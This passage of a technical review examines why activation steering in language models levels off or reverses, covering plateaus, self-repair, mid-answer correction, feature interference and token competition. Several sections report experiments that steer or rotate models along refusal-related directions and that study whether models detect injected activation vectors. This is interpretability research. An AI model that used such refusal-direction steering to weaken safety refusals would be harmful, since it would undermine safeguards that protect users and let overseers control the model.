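Several later layers together can absorb a small change almost entirely. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions of the residual stream where small changes barely affect the model's output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. These regions form during training and are more sharply defined in larger models.

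Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, investigated which parts of GPT-2 Large produce plateaus, where changing an activation hardly changes the output. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last word, gradually moved the early activation at that word from its value in one text to its value in the other, and let the rest of the model run. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it hardly changed at first, then switched quickly from resembling the first text's output to resembling the second's, and then hardly changed again. The plateaus were flatter and the switch was sharper when there were more layers between the change and the measurement.

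Holding the outputs of the attention blocks constant throughout the interpolation made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely. This is good causal evidence that plateaus come from MLPs. Normalisation does not seem to be necessary for the plateaus, because a version of GPT-2 Large adapted to run without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves.

Plateaus explain why a small coefficient can have almost no effect, and why the slope at α = 0 can underestimate the effect of a larger one. They weaken as fewer layers remain after the vector is added, so they should matter less for steering in the middle of a model, where most steering takes place, than in these experiments.

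The interpolation ended at a second real activation, which has its own plateau. This produced the flat stretch after the switch, which looks more like saturation. A steering vector moves the residual stream in a straight line that may not pass near any other real activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), activations assembled from SAE features did not have plateaus like those around real ones. A second plateau is therefore less likely to explain saturation in general. However, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as moving activations from one attracting basin to another. The section on activations outside the model's training range covers that account.

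### Do plateaus resist real features less?

Plateaus may result from error correction. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap, so each active feature slightly activates others. Later layers would then need to suppress this noise while preserving real features. If they do, they should suppress a steering vector along a real feature less than one along an arbitrary direction.

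These comparisons depend heavily on which arbitrary directions they use as a baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim) showed that SAE reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually disruptive when compared with a better baseline.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid part of this problem by comparing each pair of candidate features with mixtures of the same two. In their main experiments, they rotated an activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement crosses a threshold. They measured it for each direction alone (θ₁ and θ₂) and for mixtures of the two, where the mixing angle φ runs from 0° (all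 of the first direction) to 90° (all of the second). They then fitted an exponent p to the formula

(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

where θ is the plateau-breaking angle for the mixture.

If p = 2, mixtures break the plateau as easily as the pure directions do, after adjusting for the difference in sensitivity between the two pure directions. If p is above 2, mixtures need a larger rotation to break the plateau, so the model is especially sensitive to the pure directions. As p tends to infinity, the two directions have independent thresholds, and a mixture breaks the plateau only when one of its two parts crosses the threshold for that direction.

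| Type of direction | Median p |
|---|---|
| Contrastive (languages, gender, sentiment and others) | 2.30 |
| SAE decoder directions | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised to change later activations | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation in ordinary activations | 1.97 |

Differences between randomly paired activations are the most useful control because they are made the same way as contrastive directions, except that the paired texts have no concept in common. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models from different developers, at other layers, and when the vector was added rather than rotated in. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell smoothly from about 2.4 to 2.0.

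The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone. At p = 2.3 the push is 4.6% larger, compared with 41% larger for fully independent thresholds. The true effect may be larger, because contrastive and SAE directions probably match the model's real features only roughly. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that plateaus might reflect general robustness rather than error correction.

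The result suggests that later layers resist steering along a well-chosen feature slightly less than steering along a blend of features. It concerns the coefficient at which an effect first appears, and does not explain why the effect would level off at larger coefficients.

### A limit on how much later blocks can cancel

Everything the later blocks add to the stream, R(α), stays below some maximum length M, as explained in the section on normalisation. Steering can therefore change R(α) by at most 2M, so the later blocks can cancel at most a fraction 2M/α of a steering vector of length α. This fraction tends to zero as α grows.

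Finlayson and colleagues encountered this limit when they tried to probe models along straight lines. In models that normalise each block's output as well as its input, a block's effect on an activation with a very large norm approached adding a constant vector.

The bound alone does not rule out strong cancellation at ordinary doses, such as a dose of 1, because M can be large. If the 21 layers of GPT-2 XL from layer 20 to layer 40 all wrote directly against a steering vector, at the sizes estimated earlier, they could cancel a vector about ten times as long as the stream at layer 20. No one has observed anything close to this.

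The way the blocks' response approaches its maximum is more informative. Suppose the later blocks cancel 70% of a very small vector, as in Rushing and Nanda's example, and that their response is proportional to the normalised component along v, which is η/√(1 + η²) at a relative dose of η. The share they cancel is then 0.7/√(1 + η²), which falls as the dose rises. The table shows the result, assuming v is perpendicular to h and the rest of the stream is unchanged. The last two columns give the component along v after the final normalisation.

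| Relative dose η | Share cancelled | With cancellation | Without cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 49% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With cancellation, the component grows slowly at first, then faster, and flattens only when normalisation dominates, whereas without cancellation its growth slows from the start. Doubling the dose from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the component by 2.5 with cancellation and by 1.6 without it. This self-repair therefore delays saturation. The numbers are illustrative, but the curve is S-shaped whenever later blocks cancel a large share of a small vector and a smaller share of a large one. Activation plateaus and the weakening that Patrawala and colleagues observed both suggest that later blocks behave this way.

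Self-repair could still cause saturation or reversal if it began only above some value of α, since an MLP neuron can stay inactive until its input crosses a threshold. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds per unit of α, and at α = 4 a group of neurons activates and begins to subtract 1.5 per unit. The net effect rises to 4 and then falls to 1 by α = 10. The neurons' output has a maximum, however, so this decline must end. If the text stayed coherent and normalisation had not yet flattened the curve, the effect would then rise again. A dip followed by a second rise would be a sign of this kind of self-repair, whereas the reversal that normalisation produces on the direct path is never followed by a second rise.

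No published experiment seems to have looked for such neurons along a steering curve. Rushing and Nanda found that later components can cancel more than 100% of a change on individual tokens, but they made the change by removing heads and did not vary its size. A direct test would measure, at each coefficient α, how much the later blocks' output changes along the steering vector and how much that output changes the log-odds, then divide both by α. Self-repair would be a plausible cause if the share that the later blocks cancel rose as the curve flattened. If that share fell, as it does in the table, self-repair would explain only why steering is weak at small coefficients.

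### Correction in the middle of an answer

A model can also counteract steering through the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with unrelated SAE features. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B with a feature for body positions while asking how to calculate a probability. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though steering was still active.

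The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored an average of about 30 out of 100 for relevance. At these strengths, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved after a restart in fewer than 1% of responses. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

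The model does not need to detect the steering vector to restart its answer, because reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers to the same model without steering and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Active steering made corrections rarer and less successful. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded.

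The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 episodes where the correction had succeeded, the corrected text scored 54.5 for relevance. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no such passage it scored 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement, and suggest that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may account for the rest. But they selected these episodes because the correction had worked, while the comparison texts were fresh samples, so selection could also account for part of the gap.

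There is some evidence that the model's internal features contribute to self-correction during steering. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 SAE features whose activation differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of responses in which the model restarted its answer from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features of similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. About half of the 26 features were more active on on-topic text, so the group does not consist only of features that detect off-topic text.

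Mid-answer correction is probably too rare to explain the saturation seen in most steering studies. It would lower the share of off-topic responses by about four percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter model and by less than one in the smaller models. It would not lower a score that counts any mention of a concept, because the off-topic opening remains in the response. But these rates cover only explicit restarts, and a model may also drift back to the subject without saying so. An instruction can also make restarts much more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses.

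Mid-answer correction also varies with steering strength in a way that fits saturation poorly. In a sweep of ten strengths, successful corrections peaked at 1% of responses slightly below the calibrated strength, then became rarer at higher strengths as the text turned repetitive. Correction would therefore lower the curve most in the middle of the range and less at the top. It can't affect the log-odds of a single next token measured after a fixed text, because the model hasn't generated any steered text to correct. If a curve flattens for whole responses but not for single tokens, mid-answer correction is one possible reason, along with the effects of scoring whole responses described earlier.

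## Interference from other features

A steering vector can also activate other features. Models store more features than the residual stream has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the feature directions can't all be perpendicular. Adding one direction therefore adds a little of many others. If some of these features oppose the target behaviour, and more of them become active as the coefficient grows, the steering effect could level off or reverse.

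### How overlap switches features on

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory. Its basic model again treats the state h as a sum of feature directions, here wⱼ with values fⱼ. If the directions have length one, reading feature i with a dot product gives

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all the other features j

The sum on the right is the interference. A model can tolerate it if few features are active at once and the readout is nonlinear. For example, two features can be stored in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Any linear readout then leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rarely active together. With more dimensions, a threshold can remove small interference, but it also shrinks genuine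 activations.

Steering can make the interference too large for the threshold to remove, and more features switch on as the coefficient α increases. To use invented numbers, suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.2 with the steering vector and stays at zero until its input exceeds 20. The steering vector contributes 0.2α to that input, so the feature switches on when α exceeds 100. With the same threshold, a feature with a cosine of 0.5 switches on when α exceeds 40, and one with a cosine of 0.1 when α exceeds 200.

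These thresholds allow overlap to bend the steering curve, which it cannot do under a fixed linear readout. Suppose the steering vector adds Bα to the log-odds directly, and each unit of feature j's activation above its threshold Tⱼ adds uⱼ. With cⱼ for the cosine, the total change is

Bα + Σ uⱼ · max(0, cⱼα − Tⱼ)

Suppose B is 0.04 and only one other feature switches on, at α = 100. By that point the log-odds have risen by 4. If the feature supports the behaviour, with u = 0.3, the slope increases to 0.10 and the total rise reaches 14 at α = 200. If it opposes the behaviour, with u = −0.3, the slope becomes −0.02 and the total rise falls to 2 at α = 200. Interference can make the curve steeper, flatten it or reverse it. When many features switch on and their effects have random signs, the effects largely cancel, so a lasting decline requires the new features to oppose the behaviour on average.

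Normalisation limits how many other features steering can switch on. Suppose the residual stream has length 200, the steering vector is perpendicular to it, and each feature switches on when its input exceeds 20. If normalisation restores the stream to length 200 before it reaches the features, a feature with a cosine of 0.2 to the steering vector switches on at α = 115 instead of 100. A feature with a cosine of 0.1 never switches on, because its input approaches 20 without exceeding it. Normalisation can also switch features off, because it shrinks everything the prompt contributed. A feature with an ordinary input of 25 and no overlap with the steering vector falls below the threshold once α exceeds 150.

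The same geometry suggests that random overlap alone would not activate more and more features. A vector's typical component along a random direction depends only on its length and the number of dimensions. Normalisation fixes the length, so a feature with a random direction receives about as much interference at a dose of 3 as with no steering. Steering changes which unrelated features receive the most interference, and pushes each of them by a similar amount at every token, but it should not greatly increase the number that cross their thresholds. Any large increase must come from features that overlap with the steering vector more than chance would predict.

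### Features in crowded neighbourhoods

Some SAE features have decoder directions similar to those of many other features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity for refusal-related features. Their main measure, neighbour density, is a feature's average cosine with the 50 closest decoder directions in the same SAE. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, neighbour density averaged 0.19, and the average cosine with the single closest direction was 0.39. With the same number of random directions in a space of the same dimension, the 50 closest would have an average cosine of about 0.06.

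They then tested whether crowding predicts how hard a feature is to steer. For each feature, they added its decoder direction at coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and generated answers to 100 safety-related prompts. They recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the rank correlations between this coefficient and the two measures of crowding, excluding features that never reached the threshold. A negative correlation means that features in crowded neighbourhoods needed a smaller coefficient.

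| Model and layer | Features | Neighbour density | Closest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 | −0.299 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 89 | −0.435 | −0.404 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 | −0.425 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 | −0.490 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.327 | −0.409 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 | −0.266 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.220 | −0.163 |
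| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 | about 0 |

At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, much of the steered text was incoherent and the correlations were not significant. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the coefficient among features that reached the threshold. Features that never reached it tended to have more crowded neighbourhoods, which is the opposite of the pattern elsewhere. Even in Gemma, crowding predicted the order of the features but almost nothing about the size of the coefficient.

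Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded feature also activates its neighbours, which helps if they too promote refusal. In support, they found that the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features (0.129 against 0.038). However, they did not measure whether steering activated the neighbours. A simpler explanation is that the easily steered features themselves point more nearly along the refusal direction, and their neighbours do too because they are close by. These features would then need a smaller coefficient even if steering activated none of their neighbours. The steering runs are interventions, but the link between crowding and ease of steering is a correlation, and neighbour activation is an interpretation of it.

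The study concerns the coefficient at which the effect first becomes noticeable, not the one at which it declines. If recruitment is real, crowded features might also saturate or reverse sooner. Researchers could check this with the same sweeps, but they would need a better way to score responses at high coefficients. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, and at a coefficient of 20 this count agreed with an independent judge on only half of the responses, largely because repetitive text contains no refusal phrases.

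Whether a neighbouring feature activated by steering helps or hurts can also depend on what the study measures. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled as mentions of tennis that, when steered, produced text about other sports. That text would score well on a measure of sports vocabulary but poorly on a measure of tennis content. If other sports displaced tennis as the coefficient rose, the tennis score would fall while the text stayed coherent. This single example doesn't show that neighbouring features caused the unexpected output, since the feature's label may have been too narrow.

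### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested how features combine by steering three at once in Qwen3-1.7B. They chose features labelled philosophy of mind (29108), AI disclaimers (26221, whose curve appears earlier) and wonder about the cosmos (4405). Their directions are close to perpendicular, with pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24.

Suppressing any one of the three features at a coefficient of −500 left the answers to the practical tasks intact, but suppressing all three at that coefficient made the same tasks fail. The soup recipe kept its headings and layout but filled them with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+", and the explanation of a car engine kept repeating "high-pressure". Suppressing the features in pairs left most recipes and tyre instructions readable, but every pair broke the engine explanation.

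Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another, so that when one is suppressed, the other two still supply meaningful content. Suppressing all three caused the model to produce an empty template, but substitution is their interpretation, because the experiment measured the text and not whether the remaining features became more active. If substitution occurs, it could flatten a suppression curve, since related features would sustain a behaviour as the steered one weakened.

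However, the joint vector was also almost twice as long as each single vector, so the collapse could have come from the size of the intervention, regardless of which features it contained.

### Equal distortion, different damage

To separate the effect of a distortion's size from that of its direction, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared vectors that distort the residual stream by almost the same amount: the joint vector at −500, feature 29108 alone at −1000, and 50 random directions at −1000. Each stretched the stream by a factor of about 1.5 and left a cosine of 0.64 between steered and unsteered states. They then counted responses containing placeholder text, defined as at least two bracketed codes in capital letters or any code of the "Vc. 100+" type.

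| Steering in Qwen3-1.7B | Stretch | Placeholder text | Flagged by the standard detector | Diversity relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together | 1.50 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Feature 29108 alone | 1.57 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random directions | 1.58 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Placeholder text was almost 40 times as common with the three features as with random directions, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (4.8% to 18.7% against 0.1% to 0.5%). The real difference may be larger, because three of the six responses flagged under random steering contained only ordinary abbreviations, such as "fiscal year (FY)". If damage depended only on how much a vector changes the length and direction of the residual stream, all three conditions should fail in the same way and about equally often. So normalisation can't be the whole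 explanation, because its effect on the prompt's contribution depends on the length and angle of the added vector, not on which concept it represents.

Random directions also did substantial damage in Qwen on the other two measures. They triggered the standard detector twice as often as the three features did and reduced diversity almost as much. Direction therefore changed the kind of damage more clearly than the total amount. The placeholder measure is also biased towards the joint condition, because one of its two patterns matches a code that appears in the joint outputs. The seven failures came from only three of the six prompts, and four of the failures came from the soup recipe.

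A further control tested whether suppressing any three features would have the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected five other sets of three features that were active on practical tasks but not specific to introspective answers, and matched them to the original set for near-perpendicularity and total length. None of the 360 responses contained the placeholder text of an empty template, but the standard detector flagged 8.3% to 54.2% of responses per set, more than for the original three. Of the two kinds of failure, only the empty template was therefore specific to the original set.

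The evidence that direction affects the amount of damage is stronger in the other two models. The table shows the share of practical answers that the standard detector flagged when the vectors had equal length.

| Model and direction of steering | Three features together | One feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, amplification | 58.3% | not tested | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, suppression | 2.8% | not tested | 5.0% |
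| Llama-3.1-8B, amplification | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, suppression | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

Lexical diversity also differed between the conditions in Llama, including under amplification, where the detector found little. Under suppression, it was 0.30 of baseline for the three features, 0.27 for one feature and 0.90 for random directions. Under amplification, it was 0.42, 0.79 and 0.94 of baseline, respectively. Feature directions reduced diversity much more than random directions of the same length. Under suppression, one feature reduced it about as much as three, so combining features had no effect there beyond that of lengthening the vector.

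These experiments are good causal evidence that the damage depends on more than the size of the steering vector, but they do not show that overlap with other features is the reason. Feature directions may do more harm because they activate more neighbouring features, or because later layers use them and are mostly unaffected by random directions. The experiments also measure damage at only a few fixed coefficients and do not show that interference turns a rising steering curve into a falling one.

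Related features can reinforce each other, as amplifying the same three Qwen features together shows. At a joint coefficient of +500, 32 of 36 practical answers contained philosophical nouns, compared with 25 of 45 when feature 29108 alone distorted the stream by about the same amount. Diversity had fallen below 0.4 of baseline in both cases, so these counts measure philosophical vocabulary, not coherent philosophical answers. At +1000, only one of 36 practical answers contained these nouns, but the detector flagged every response, so the drop reflects breakdown.

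### An attention head that opposes the steering

Interference can also come from a model component whose response to the steering vector opposes it. Cheng and colleagues found such a component in their study of refusal steering in Gemma 2 2B. They took the fixed vector that each attention head outputs in response to the steering vector and listed the vocabulary tokens that this output favours. One influential head favoured words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition". Head 6 in layer 17 gave no coherent list, but when they reversed the sign of its vector, the list contained words related to harm. They conclude that this head removes harm-related concepts during steering.

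The head also had a strongly negative importance score, meaning its response to steering pushed the next-token prediction back towards the unsteered one. The score uses gradients at ten fractions of the full steering strength to approximate the result of an intervention. Cheng and colleagues suggest that representing a concept in some heads may force others to represent its opposite, "possibly due to superposition", but they did not test this.

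Even if the explanation is right, this head probably can't produce a reversal by itself. With a fixed attention pattern, it cancels roughly the same share of the effect at every coefficient. Like proportional self-repair, this lowers the curve without changing its shape. The head could change the shape if its attention shifts or if its output pushes a later feature over a threshold. Repeating the coefficient sweep with the head's response to steering removed would show how much the head matters at each coefficient.

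### The dip in Angular Steering

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen attribute a fall in general ability to interference. They tested six models on a set of small benchmarks while rotating activations in 10° steps through a full circle, in a plane containing the refusal direction. Most models kept their accuracy around the whole circle, but Qwen2.5-3B did worse on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. This arc lies mostly on the side opposite the refusal direction, which is at 0°.

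Vu and Nguyen propose that several features share the steering plane in this model, so rotating an activation away from one feature turns it towards another. They expect smaller models to be more vulnerable because they have fewer dimensions in which to keep features apart. In these tests, they rotated only activations that already pointed towards refusal. When they rotated every activation, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text, while models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent. The smaller models still produced refusal phrases, but often in other languages (mainly Chinese for Qwen), even though the prompts were in English.

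Vu and Nguyen applied the rotation but did not identify or remove a competing feature, so that feature's role in the dip is an interpretation. Activations unlike any that occurred in training could produce the same dip. Part of the fall in mathematics scores came from formatting, because the model often reached the right answer but did not present it in the required form. The dip is in general ability rather than the steered behaviour, so it isn't a reversal of the steering effect.

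### Removing the competing features

A direct test of interference would remove the competing features during strong steering and check whether the decline disappears. No published experiment seems to have done this across a range of steering coefficients, but a few come close.

The closest evidence of interference from other features is in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies how models detect that a researcher has added a concept vector to their activations. Features called evidence carriers, found soon after the steered layer, respond to the added vector and suppress "gate" features in later layers. According to the summary in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the gates produce the model's default answer that it has noticed nothing. Removing all the evidence carriers at a steering strength of 4 roughly doubled the gates' activation,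 from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950.

This is causal evidence that a steering vector can act through intermediate features that switch others off. But here the intermediate features help the model report the added vector, so they do not oppose the measured behaviour. The result also covers only one kind of question, and it describes how strongly the gates activate rather than how a steered concept rises and falls in the text.

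McKenzie and colleagues set 26 features to zero in their study of self-correction, which provides another partial check for interference. If these features had been counteracting the steering vector from the start, removing them should have made the model's first attempts less relevant to the question. The average relevance score barely changed, from 26.3 to 27.4 out of 100. This is only weak evidence against interference in general, because the researchers did not choose the features for overlapping with or opposing the steering vector.

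Another approach removes the overlap from the steering vector and leaves the features unchanged. Luo and colleagues did this for query steering by projecting out directions that draw attention away from important tokens. The projection protected other abilities but did not raise the highest steering score, so the interference it removed was not limiting the steered behaviour.

For a fuller test, a researcher would first record which features in later layers switch on between the peak of a steering curve and the point where the effect has clearly fallen. The researcher would then hold only those that lower the log-odds of the target behaviour, keeping them at their values from the peak, because some of the others may carry the steering effect itself. A comparison run would hold an equal number of the other newly active features. If the decline disappeared only in the first case, interference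 would be causing it. An SAE may describe strongly steered activations poorly, so the researcher should also check how much of each activation it fails to reconstruct.

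## Competition between output tokens

The final softmax can make a token's probability level off or fall as the steering coefficient grows, even if every earlier step is linear. Token probabilities sum to one, so a token can become less likely while its logit rises, if other logits rise faster. For example, steering towards joy might raise the logits of both "happy" and "ecstatic", but if the logit of "ecstatic" rose faster, "happy" would eventually become less likely.

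Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model where steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′)), summed over all tokens z′

Here p(z) is the probability of token z without steering, and M(z) measures how strongly z expresses the concept. In an example with three tokens, the starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89, and the M values are 1, 2 and 0. The first two tokens express the concept, and the third stands for all other tokens.

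| α | First token (M = 1) | Second token (M = 2) | Third token (M = 0) | First and second together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The first token's probability peaks at about 0.35 near α = 2.24 and falls to about 0.06 at α = 5, even though its logit rises by 1 for each unit of α. The second token starts out ten times less likely, but its logit rises by 2 per unit, so it eventually becomes more likely than the first. A researcher who tracked only the first token would report a reversal, even though the concept's total probability rises throughout.

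### Where M comes from

In the simplified model, the steered logits are W(h + αv), with no later blocks or normalisation, and v is a contrastive direction. Steering therefore adds α times the difference in average logits between contexts that show the concept and contexts that don't. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Its logits are then log-probabilities, up to a constant that the softmax ignores, which gives

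M(z) = (average log p(z) in concept contexts) − (average log p(z) in the other contexts)

They call M(z) the token's log-odds, but it compares one token's probability in two kinds of context, not the probabilities of two outcomes.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also make strong assumptions about the text. They assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that every context contains tokens from only one concept. They also assume that a token has probability a after contexts of its own concept and a lower probability, b, after all other contexts. It follows that M(z) is log(a/b), which is positive, for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens.

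### When a single token peaks

The slope of a token's probability is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses probability once the average has passed it. The average always rises with α, because its own slope is the variance of M. In the example, it goes from 0.12 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 2.24 and 1.93 at α = 5.

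Theorem 3.3 follows from this. If a token's M is neither the highest nor the lowest in the vocabulary, its probability rises to a single peak, where M̄(α) = M(z), and then falls. Target tokens with the highest M gain probability at every α, and tokens with the lowest M lose it at every α. Among tokens that peak, every token in the target concept peaks at a larger α than every token outside it.

A token's probability can also peak below α = 0. For example, a rare fourth token with an M of 0.05 would lose probability as soon as α rose above 0, even though steering raises its logit, because the average M is already 0.12.

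The position of the peak depends on the prompt. If the second token started at 0.10 and the third at 0.80, the first would peak at α = 1.04 with a probability of 0.15. The same token's probability can therefore be rising on one prompt and falling on another at the same coefficient.

### The concept as a whole

Theorem 3.6 concerns whole concepts. Let P(α) be the total probability of all tokens in a concept. The proof shows that

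log( P(α) / (1 − P(α)) ) = r + ν(α), where ν(α) = ∫₀^α (μ_in(t) − μ_out(t)) dt

Here r is the concept's log-odds without steering, and μ_in and μ_out are the weighted averages of M inside and outside the concept. The theorem expresses the same result with a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function:

P(α) − P(0) = ½ · ( tanh((r + ν(α))/2) − tanh(r/2) )

The paper divides both sides by the number of tokens in the concept. For the target concept, μ_in is positive and μ_out is zero or negative, so the log-odds always rise as α increases, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

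The slope of the log-odds can change with α. In the three-token example, it grows from 1.09 at α = 0 to 1.94 at α = 5 because the second token makes up a growing share of the concept. Competition within the concept therefore increases the slope, while competition among the tokens outside it reduces the slope by raising μ_out. The slope stays positive, however, and at large α it approaches the gap between the highest M inside the concept and the highest M outside. In this model, the target concept's probability flattens only because it approaches 100%, so competition between tokens can't explain a plateau in its log-odds.

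If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero as α goes to either +∞ or −∞, because the theorem's limit for the change in that probability is −P(0). The paper says in its prose that the probability returns to its unsteered value, but the proof supports the limit of −P(0).

A concept like this can also rise before it disappears. The paper illustrates its setting with a small vocabulary of lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Suppose steering from uppercase towards lowercase gives lowercase letters an M of 1, uppercase letters −1 and Greek letters 0. On a prompt where uppercase starts at 80%, Greek at 15% and lowercase at 5%, the Greek letters rise to 27% at α = 1.39 as uppercase declines, then fall to 2% at α = 5 as lowercase takes over. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted AI disclaimers while steering Llama's feature for talk about AI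 capabilities, and the rate of disclaimers also peaked at intermediate coefficients. Competition may explain this peak, but counts over whole responses can't confirm it.

A decline to zero seems to conflict with earlier work by Park and colleagues. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes their intervention as changing the target concept while leaving unchanged any off-target concepts that can vary independently of it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the results disagree because the two studies make different assumptions and define concept probability differently. The results are compatible if "unchanged" refers to the ratio of two alternatives' probabilities. Under the reweighting formula, two tokens with equal M keep the same ratio at every α, even as both become very unlikely.

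### The cost in cross-entropy

Theorem 3.8 gives the increase in cross-entropy on the training data for small α:

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · α² · Σ πⱼ · Varⱼ(M), summed over contexts j

Here πⱼ is the share of the training data with context j, and Varⱼ(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that might follow that context. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so a small step in either direction raises it.

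The approximation is accurate only when α is near zero. In the three-token example, it gives an increase of 0.016 at α = 0.5, where the exact value is 0.019. At α = 5 it gives 1.6, but the exact value is 4.9.

Steering can still improve predictions on selected text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding a wedding vector to GPT-2 XL lowered perplexity on sentences from wedding-related documents. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the average over all the training text. An experimenter who chooses wedding documents in advance knows something about the next words that the model may not know.

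Researchers used similar curves before there was a theory for them. To get a single score for how well a concept can be steered, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis et al., 2024) assumes that the change in concept probability follows tanh(α) and that the logarithm of perplexity, which is the cross-entropy, grows as α². It bases both assumptions on observations of Llama 2 and Mistral models and does not present them as laws, so the curves' agreement with the theorems is not a separate test of them.

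### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theorems on the same eleven models and twelve concepts they used to test the limit at very large coefficients. The models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and the concepts included traits such as evil and sycophancy and topics such as coding and medicine. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages expressing each concept. The contrasting passages either expressed the opposite or came from giving the model an empty prompt.

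They plotted the probabilities of some of the eight tokens that were most likely to come next at α = 200. When they steered at middle and late layers, most of these probabilities peaked at a smaller α and a few kept rising, as Theorem 3.3 predicts. The pattern was the same when they steered only the last token or built the vector from just ten passages of each kind.

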